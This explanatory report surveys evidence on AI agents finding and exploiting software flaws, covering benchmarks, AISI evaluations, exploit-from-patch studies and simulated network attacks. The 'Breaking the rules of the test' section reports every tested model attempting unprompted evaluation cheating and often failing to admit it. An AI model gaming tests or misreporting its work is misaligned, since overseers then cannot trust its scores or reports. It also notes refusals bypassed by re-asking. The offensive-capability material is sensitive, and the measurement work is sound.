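# AI vulnerability discovery and automated penetration testing: the evidence on capabilities and systemic cyber risk

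## What vulnerabilities and penetration tests are, and how AI agents work on them

AI vulnerability discovery means using artificial intelligence to find weaknesses in software, hardware or the procedures around them. Automated penetration testing means using software to carry out authorised break-ins that show an organisation where its defences fail. Specialists long did most of this work by hand, but large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, now do a growing share of it. Testers and criminals need much the same skills, so this progress affects both. It also affects systemic cyber risk, the chance that one failure harms many organisations at once, because so many run the same software.

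### One missing check

Suppose a company sells a program that prints library membership cards. Its programmers reserved memory for a name of 20 characters but forgot to make the program check the name's length. Nobody notices for years. Then a clerk pastes in a full postal address by mistake, and the program writes the extra characters over whatever comes next in memory and crashes.

The missing check is a vulnerability (or flaw), a weakness that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. Programmers call this kind a buffer overflow. It may only crash the program, but the extra characters can also contain instructions. According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook for testers from the US standards institute NIST, the computer may then run those instructions with the program's own privileges, which are often an administrator's.

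A long name that only makes the program crash is a proof of concept. An exploit is an input shaped to make the program do something useful to an intruder, such as listing every member's home address. If the exploit works over a network and lets the intruder run their own program on the library's machine, it achieves remote code execution. The repair, or patch, is a line of code that rejects names longer than 20 characters.

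Once thousands of libraries own the program, they need a common name for the flaw, which the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) supplies. The catalogue dates from 1999, and the MITRE corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. Each entry gives an identifier, the type of flaw, the software's maker and the affected code. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first chance to assign the identifier to the organisation best placed to judge the flaw, often the maker. They allow a flaw to have an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

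Two more of those rules matter when counting CVEs. Products that share the same faulty code share one number, so a single entry may stand for a flaw in one obscure tool or in a component on millions of machines. The catalogue also covers only products, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones does not get a CVE number, even though it is a vulnerability in the broad sense.

### From the mistake to the installed fix

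In the library example, the programmer makes the mistake in 2015. A researcher finds it in March 2026 and tells the company privately. The company asks the researcher to keep the flaw secret while it works on a patch, an arrangement called an embargo. In May, they publish the flaw, its CVE entry and the patch on the same day. Most libraries install the patch that week, but one small-town library doesn't install it until November.

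Until March the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the maker of the product. People also use the word for a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, so a theft in April would count as a zero-day attack too. From May it was an N-day, a disclosed flaw that some systems still have. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. It was a few days for most of the libraries and six months for the last one. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the company repaired.

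In real software, the longest stage of a vulnerability's life can be the years before anyone discovers it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was in many of the world's systems for nearly two and a half years before its discovery in spring 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half million secure servers, according to *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), a press release from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library used by nearly every major service that handles video, went undiscovered for much longer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a mistake a programmer made in 2003. The mistake was harmless until 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it and turned it into a vulnerability. Claude Mythos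 Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found it in 2026.

Such dates mark when a defender found the flaw. An attacker who found it earlier would have had good reason to keep it secret, so the true length of the zero-day period is often unknown.

### Breaking in with permission

At the start of a penetration test, the client and the testers agree in writing on which machines are in scope, which methods are off limits and when the work may happen, and management signs the agreement. The testers then find out which machines respond, which software and versions they run, and sometimes who works for the client. They compare this information with lists of known flaws and choose where to attack.

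The testers' first successful attack rarely gives them full access. It may give them one employee's account, which they use to learn more about the network, try to gain administrator rights (privilege escalation) and reach other machines (lateral movement). NIST depicts this process as a loop from attack back to discovery, because each foothold lets the testers see more than they could before. They report throughout the test and finish with a document that lists the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends fixes.

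A penetration test's starting point limits what it can show. In an external test, the testers may have only a range of network addresses. In an internal test, they start with some access, typically that of an ordinary employee, so the test does not show how an intruder would gain that access. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) also distinguishes overt tests from covert ones. In a covert test, the client's technical staff do not know that the test is under way, so it also measures whether they notice and how they respond.

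Searching code for flaws is a different job from penetration testing. The searcher works on a private copy of one product, can crash it repeatedly without harming anyone, and looks for flaws that every installation of that version shares. A penetration tester looks for a route through one organisation's live systems. The route may not involve a new flaw, because careless settings, an old N-day and a guessed password can be enough. Mistakes can also do more damage on live systems. Happe and Cito (2026) point out in *Cochise* that an exploit can crash its target, mapping can set off alarms and repeated password guesses can lock accounts, and that the tester sees only part of the network. Skill at one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence of skill at the other.

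Labour also limits penetration testing. NIST judged in 2008 that one test a year may be enough, with cheaper automatic scans in between, because penetration tests are expensive and put live systems at risk.

### Scanners, fuzzers and sanitizers

The vulnerability scanner that runs those scans identifies the software on each machine and looks it up in a database of known flaws. It reports that a flaw may be present, but it is often wrong, so a penetration tester then exploits the flaw to confirm it. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. In the library program, a static analyser could flag the place that copies a name into memory without a length check. A person then has to work out whether any real input could trigger the problem.

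Fuzzing runs a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes, whereas static analysis warns of possible flaws. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached, and keep altering those that reached new code. A fuzzer testing the card printer would soon try a name that is too long. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, think fuzzing spread much more widely than static analysis largely because it produces a crash that anyone can reproduce. By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free service that runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects, had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

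A program can also write outside its allotted memory without crashing, so a fuzzer that only detects crashes will miss some errors. Sanitizers catch many of these. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known one. When a programmer builds a program with AddressSanitizer, the tool places forbidden zones around each block of memory and keeps a separate record of which bytes the program may access. The program checks this record before every read or write, and if the access is illegal, it stops at once and prints where the error happened. The tool also quarantines memory that the program has released for a while, so it can catch later attempts to use it.

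This checking slowed programs by 73% on average in the 2012 tests, and LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of two times. That is acceptable in testing but rarely in everyday use. Serebryany and colleagues reported no false positives after they fixed some early conflicts with other software. The tool can still miss errors, for instance when a stray access jumps over the forbidden zone and lands in another block that the program is allowed to use.

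Fuzzing has larger blind spots. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for seven years. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the fuzzers reached only about 19% of GStreamer's code. Fuzzers can also miss flaws in code they do reach. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without hitting the single value that makes it divide by zero. A flaw that shows one library member another member's record may not cause a crash for a fuzzer to detect.

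In August 2016 DARPA tried to automate the whole cycle. More than 100 teams entered its Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven machines met in the Las Vegas final, on an isolated network full of programs that nobody had analysed before. With no human help, each machine had to find the flaws in those programs, patch its own copies and look for weaknesses in its opponents. *CGC*, DARPA's page on the programme, lists points for protecting machines, finding vulnerabilities and keeping the software working, so switching everything off was not a viable defence. A system named Mayhem won the $2 million prize, as *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* (Kerner, 2016) reported the next day. DARPA called the event a proof of principle, which seems right, because the machines did in seconds what usually took people months, but on software that the organisers had written for the contest.

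### Read, guess, run, look, try again

A language model by itself only produces text. In the first systems that used one for penetration testing, the model gave advice, and a person typed the commands and copied the results back (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*). An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, without a person relaying commands and results. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the output to the model and starts the next round.

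In the library program, the loop might start with the model reading the code that stores a name, seeing no length check and hypothesizing that a long name will overrun the memory. It writes a test with a 60-character name and runs it, but the card prints normally. The model reads on and finds that the entry form trims long names before they reach that code. It looks for another way in, finds that the program can also import names from a spreadsheet, and sees no code that trims them. It imports a long name, and the sanitizer reports an illegal write. The model then writes up the flaw and includes the file that triggers it.

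Glazunov and Brand built an early version of this, with a tool for browsing code, another for running small scripts, a debugger for watching the program run, and a reporter that sent any claim of success to an automatic check. They tried it on a set of small test programs from Meta. In Meta's own test, a model received the code and had to answer with one input string, without reasoning first or running anything. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tasks under those rules. With the tools, the same model scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 when allowed twenty. A low score may therefore be due to the test rather than the model, and every published result in this field depends on the model, the scaffold and the number of attempts allowed.

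Scaffolds have since become simpler as models improved. Carlini and colleagues put the target program in an isolated container, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it work. They assigned each copy of the agent a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Happe and Cito needed a 630-line scaffold for penetration testing, which runs for hours. Its planner keeps track of the whole test and picks the next task, and its executor issues the commands, reads the output and corrects its own errors.

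### Why an automatic check matters so much

Language models write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. In many fields, only an expert can tell whether a report is correct, so a large volume of output is a burden. Memory errors can be checked automatically by running the program on the reported input and seeing whether the sanitizer detects an illegal access. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bug reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 proved real. Carlini and colleagues credit this kind of check for the result.

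The automatic check also makes an agent that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts useful, because a user can pay for a hundred runs and keep the one that worked without reading all hundred reports. Developers can also use the check in training by rewarding the model each time an attempt passes, which He and colleagues regard as the newest phase in the design of penetration-testing agents. This reward has led agents to find attack strategies that nobody had documented before.

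A check confirms only what it tests, though. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of Meta's harder tasks accidentally included a trivial way to crash the program, unrelated to the intended flaw. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. A crash also doesn't show how serious a flaw is, so Carlini and colleagues had another agent discard trivial findings and paid human experts to review the most severe ones before disclosure.

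### Four different achievements

The sanitizer confirms that an agent has found a flaw, but exploiting the flaw is a separate task. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, stress that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reachable, not whether an attacker could use it to do harm. Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than finding it. Claude Opus 4.6's 112 Firefox reports were all correct, but it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. The old FFmpeg flaw was also real, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

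To complete an intrusion, an attacker must get from a first foothold to something of value, across several machines, without losing access along the way or, outside a laboratory, being stopped. An attacker can do this without discovering any new vulnerabilities. On a practice network, each of the two models that Happe and Cito tested used common Windows weaknesses to take over all three groups of machines in three out of five runs. The agents started from a computer already inside the network, which resembled that of a badly maintained small business.

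Widespread loss also requires many organisations with the same weakness at the same time, attackers willing to strike them together, patches that arrive too late, and damage that the victims cannot quickly undo. Sanitizers and simulated networks cannot test for these conditions. Heartbleed exposed half a million servers, but that figure does not measure how much anyone lost as a result.

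## Tests on known flaws

Testers usually measure how well an agent finds or exploits flaws by giving it tasks built from flaws that people have already found and fixed. Because the testers know what a correct answer looks like, a program can score the agent's work. Researchers call a fixed set of such tasks a benchmark.

### Scoring against the patch

In the library example, a tester would keep one copy of the card printer from before the May patch and one from after it. The agent receives the old copy and has to produce a file that triggers the flaw. A script feeds that file to both copies. If only the old copy crashes, the agent has found the flaw that the patch repaired. If both crash, the agent has found a different bug and gets no credit.

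*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built on this principle. Each task is based on a real flaw that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in one of 188 open-source projects. In the standard version, the agent receives the pre-patch source code, a runnable copy of the program, and a short description of the flaw with its rough location and cause. It can submit an input, see what happens and try again. In the hardest version, the agent receives the code but no description. In the easiest, it receives everything in the standard version plus a record of the original crash and the patch, which is roughly what an attacker has during the patch gap.

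In the first published CyberGym results, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. GPT-5 scored 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting and 7.7% when it could not. The developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have since reported their own CyberGym scores in release documents, which makes later scores hard to compare. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) tested downloadable models with one common scaffold but had to rely on developers' own figures for models that run only on their makers' servers. A difference of a few points between two companies' CyberGym scores may therefore come from the scaffold or the budget.

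CyberGym also covers a narrow range of flaws for its size. It includes only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and only those errors that a fuzzer had found and a sanitizer can detect.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers more than memory errors. It includes 40 flaws from 25 real systems, and organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. One flaw let any user of a website delete another user's project, because the program never checked who owned it. Each flaw is used for three tasks, making 120 in all. In Detect, the agent has to find a flaw without being told where to look. In Exploit, it reads a description of the flaw and has to carry out a specified attack. In Patch, it has to repair the code without breaking anything else.

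Few of these flaws crash a program, so a sanitizer is little help in scoring them. For Detect, the agent writes its own attack, and the scoring program runs it on the current system and on patched copies. The attack counts if it works on the current system and fails on at least one patched copy, or if it does obvious damage, such as taking the server down.

The best agents of May 2025, with up to three attempts each, scored 12.5% on Detect, where they had to find flaws themselves, 67.5% on Exploit, and 90% on Patch, where the flaws were pointed out to them. Scores rose steadily as the agents received more hints. The models tested are now several generations old, so the percentages describe the field only as of early 2025. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym, likewise tests whether an agent can patch a flaw as well as find it.

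### Puzzles, critical web flaws and an 87% success rate

Capture-the-flag tasks need no patched copy because the organiser hides a string, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. The agent scores 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 of these tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The agent receives a sentence or two about the goal, some starter files and a Linux machine with security tools. In many tasks it also has to attack a server that holds the real flag.

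Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When the benchmark launched in August 2024, no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. TakeOverBench, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of that summer, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In 2026 Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%. Cybench is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart.

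Unlike a puzzle, which contains little besides the flaw, a real web application has thousands of features that are no use to an attacker. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore rebuilds 40 real applications that had flaws listed in the CVE catalogue. The flaws were all rated critical and published within about six weeks in 2024. The agent receives the address of the running application and a list of eight outcomes that count as a successful attack, such as reading protected files or logging in as the administrator. A grading program on the same machine checks whether any of them has occurred. In one version of the test, the agent also reads the public description of the flaw, while in the other, which imitates a zero-day, it has to find the flaw itself. Rebuilding one application and reproducing its exploit took a person 5 to 24 hours, which helps explain why the benchmark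 has only 40 tasks.

When CVE-Bench launched, the best agents exploited 13% of its flaws within five attempts when given a description of the flaw. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports 10% without the description. It also lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 of the tasks. That score is for the original version of the benchmark, and auditors had found problems with how that version judged success. The benchmark's makers have since revised it twice, so the 90% doesn't show that the current CVE-Bench is nearly saturated too.

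These launch scores were much lower than an earlier, more famous result. In 2024 Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of disclosed flaws when given their descriptions and 7% without them, according to Erdem (2026), *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* A year later Fang was among the researchers behind CVE-Bench, where the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws with descriptions. Models had not become worse, but the flaws were different, and Zhu and colleagues note that the earlier tests had covered few flaws and only one type of attack on each. Descriptions also mattered much less on CVE-Bench, where they raised the number of exploited flaws from four to five. The 87% is best read as a result for a small set of flaws in 2024, and both it and the 13% are now out of date.

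### The UK institute's expert tasks

Solutions to public benchmarks can end up in models' training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, keeps its tasks private. It has just under a hundred capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require about ten years' experience.

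No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar score within weeks. The news site The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives its score as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error and smaller than the difference between the two figures for Mythos Preview. There are also few expert tasks. A 70-task version of the suite, which AISI uses for comparisons over time, has only eight, so each one accounts for 12.5 points of that version's expert score. The 19-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is harder to attribute to chance.

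### How AISI estimates a time horizon

A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. AISI therefore also estimates each model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of security tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the method.

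AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and models sometimes fail at things that people do quickly.

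To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold per year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Models had improved quickly over the winter, and the February curve began in late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason before they answer. The result does not depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time.

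Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well, by so much that AISI could no longer measure them properly with the suite. Only six of its tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI cannot find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80% if the model hardly ever fails. It could still calculate a horizon with the token limit in place, but the range of plausible values was very wide, and without the limit it could not calculate one. In May, AISI was unsure whether the two models had started a faster trend or were a one-off.

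Other groups have measured similar rates with different tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that times models on software engineering. These estimates share a method and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, but they make it unlikely that AISI's choice of tasks explains the rapid growth.

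### Paying for a higher score

The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps AISI's comparisons consistent over time but lowers the scores. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing company Irregular let models work for much longer than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

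Even so, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests judging such results by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If a $10 run succeeds one time in twenty, each success costs $200. This figure is high when the budget is too small, because almost no runs succeed, and rises again when the budget is too large, because runs that have already gone wrong keep adding to the cost.

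AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the results don't show whether an agent ran out of tokens or lacked the skill. No model finished The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

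In later figures from the same work, the best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. At the higher limit, the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 14-hour estimate is rough. It is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so unless the institute has since added longer tasks, the estimate is extrapolated beyond the data.

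### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones therefore roughly measures how long defenders have before anyone can use a given skill without restrictions.

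AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the capture-the-flag tasks, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2's general ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which also suggests a lag of about six months. In a preliminary joint test in July, the two bodies found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, also trailed the leading US closed models.

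The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a third Chinese model, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

These delays measure how long open models took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. AISI warns that they do not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were unusually large improvements on their predecessors.

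### From crash to exploit

Most of the benchmarks so far reward an agent for triggering a flaw or solving a self-contained puzzle. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked equal on several of these tests, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that many of them were close to saturation and that Mythos Preview is much better at developing exploits.

That difference first appeared in a test on Firefox 147. Carlini and colleagues repeated an earlier trial with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits against the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two a few months before. These figures count successful attempts, so many of the 181 may exploit the same flaw, but the increase is far too large to be luck.

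Two newer benchmarks test exploitation across more software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The agent receives the flawed engine and the patch, and it earns credit for each of 16 steps between triggering the flaw and running its own code. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested could trigger flaws. Mythos Preview reached the point of running its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model got that far on any flaw, and it did so on two, using a scaffold that its developer had not made public.

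ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent also receives an input that triggers the flaw, so the test measures only exploitation. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview captured the flag 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a flaw other than the intended one. Its official score is therefore 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The official score is the right measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, although either route would serve an attacker.

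Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures how much money an agent can steal from smart contracts in a simulation. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. On 12 contracts that real thieves had attacked after the start of 2026, Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next model. It was the only model to exploit every contract, which accounts for much of that lead. The dollar total depends heavily on how much money a few victims happened to hold, so it is a poor guide to general skill.

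By September 2026, ExploitBench was already too easy. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces an OpenAI table in which the model scores 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym with its production safeguards off. MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity?* describes ExploitBench as a set of 20 flaws, so OpenAI may have used a different selection from Anthropic's.

### Exploits made from patches

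*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could develop an attack from a patch with their safeguards off.

The tests began with 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the agent received the public code change, the severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and could not see the original bug report. It first had to write a web script that crashed only the old engine. Then, starting from a script that worked, it had to write an exploit that read a random secret from a file that web pages normally cannot read. The grader again required the exploit to fail on the repaired engine.

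Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and exploits for 8. Opus 4.8, the best of the other models, produced 11 crashes and 2 exploits. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. These times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so they are closer to a best case than to a typical run.

The second experiment used 21 flaws in the Microsoft Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the agent had to compare compiled programs, using standard tools that reconstruct approximate code and list what changed. It started as an ordinary user on a test machine and had to gain full control. Mythos Preview crashed the machine through 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It turned 8 of them into full exploits for about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Opus 4.8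 came close several times but completed none.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited one from the "unlikely" group. Many companies use such ratings to decide what to patch first. If the ratings are based on a human attacker with limited time, these companies may now be giving some patches too low a priority.

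These times are short compared with normal patch schedules. For the Firefox flaws, the fixes reached users a median of 19 days after appearing in the public source code. An attacker watching the code could have had the first exploit on the first day. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates on company computers in stages, usually takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those computers had received the update. Both schedules are fast for the industry. Medical devices and factory equipment often get updates only on fixed maintenance dates, and some depend on a supplier to issue them.

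None of these exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine alone instead of the whole browser, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the experiments show that a step that used to need scarce experts can now take hours and cost a few thousand dollars.

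### Memorised answers

A model may have read the solution to a known flaw during training, so test designers look for tasks newer than the model's training data. All 21 Windows flaws met this condition. Wang and colleagues added 139 recent flaws to CyberGym partly for this reason, and found no strong sign that models did better on the older ones.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a set of flaws from June to August 2026, just before its release, according to the table that noze reproduces. Memorised exploits could explain some of that gap, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. The lower score is the safer estimate of how well the model can exploit a newly public flaw, and it is still high for work that almost no model could do at the start of the year.

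### Breaking the rules of the test

An agent can also reach the right answer in a way the test was meant to rule out, so that its score overstates its skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found unprompted attempts to do this by every model it checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not break the rules more often. The true rates could be higher, because AISI used another model to detect the attempts and it may have missed some.

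These are rates of attempted shortcuts, so they do not mean that a tenth of AISI's scores are false. AISI staff read the records of test runs before publishing a result, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected shortcut has inflated a published score. This review takes time, but asking the model what it did does not replace it, because models often failed to admit what they had done. A benchmark score deserves less trust if the developer or researcher reporting it has not checked the records.

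### The same test, a hundred times

Models also behave differently from one run to the next. Most studies of AI penetration testing run each model one to ten times. Erdem ran four models 100 times each against one machine with three deliberately weak services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder in 25. A study that ran GPT-4o-mini only once would have been almost as likely to record a failure on at least one service as a full success.

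The models also failed for different reasons. The qwen model marked the task finished too early in 52 runs, while GPT-4o-mini often ran out of steps. All 39 of Claude's failures occurred because Anthropic's overloaded servers cut the runs short. An earlier draft of the study misclassified these errors as safety refusals. Claude also ran with a setting that makes its output more random, and the three commercial models had access to less of their own history than qwen did. The study is therefore better evidence that results vary than of which model is best. All four models were also small or old by 2026.

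Stronger models are more consistent, though not on every task. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for 7 of them. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Consistency matters most on a live network, where an attacker cannot discard failed attempts.

### No one on the other side

In almost all of these tests, nobody is trying to stop the agent, and setting off alarms has no consequences. The agent also often has help that a real attacker would lack. For instance, the Windows test machine was set to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, so the agent knew at once that it had reached the flaw. The main ExploitGym results come from a version with some of the software's usual defences switched off.

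This matters less for writing exploits, since attackers can also write them on their own machines with any settings they like. It matters a great deal for the later stages of a break-in, and AISI says its results do not show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Small budgets cause the opposite error, making models look weaker than they are. The two errors do not cancel out, because raising the budget does not test how the agent would cope with a defender.

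## Attacks on simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people and agents can try attacks safely. A capture-the-flag task usually ends once the agent has exploited one weakness, but on a range the agent must go on to explore the network, take over more machines and reach a goal it cannot get to directly. AISI's results on three ranges show how far the leading models got during 2026.

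### What a range adds to a puzzle

Suppose an intruder already controls the front-desk computer of a large library. The computer holds no member records, but it has a saved password for the nightly backup machine, which can read them. The intruder has to collect credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity), remember which account works on which machine, and choose the next machine without knowing whether it will help them reach the records.

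Small error rates also compound over a long attack. An agent that completed each of 32 steps 95% of the time and could not retry would finish all 32 in about 19% of runs. Real agents can go back and try something else, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice that a step has failed.

Models can therefore score similarly on short tasks but very differently on a range. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network-attack exercises, and its successor GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

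AISI scores a range by counting either the attack steps an agent completes or the runs that reach the final goal. Counting steps shows progress even when every run falls short, but it requires the builders to know the route in advance. The number of completed runs is closer to what a victim would care about, since an intruder who stops halfway may not have reached anything valuable.

### The Last Ones

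The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI built in an attack route for it to find.

In early 2026 AISI tested seven models on this range and an industrial one, and none finished. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model before Mythos Preview, completing an average of 16 steps.

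In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven incomplete attempts, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

GPT-5.5 came second, completing 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It and the first-placed model both averaged around 22 steps, according to The Decoder.

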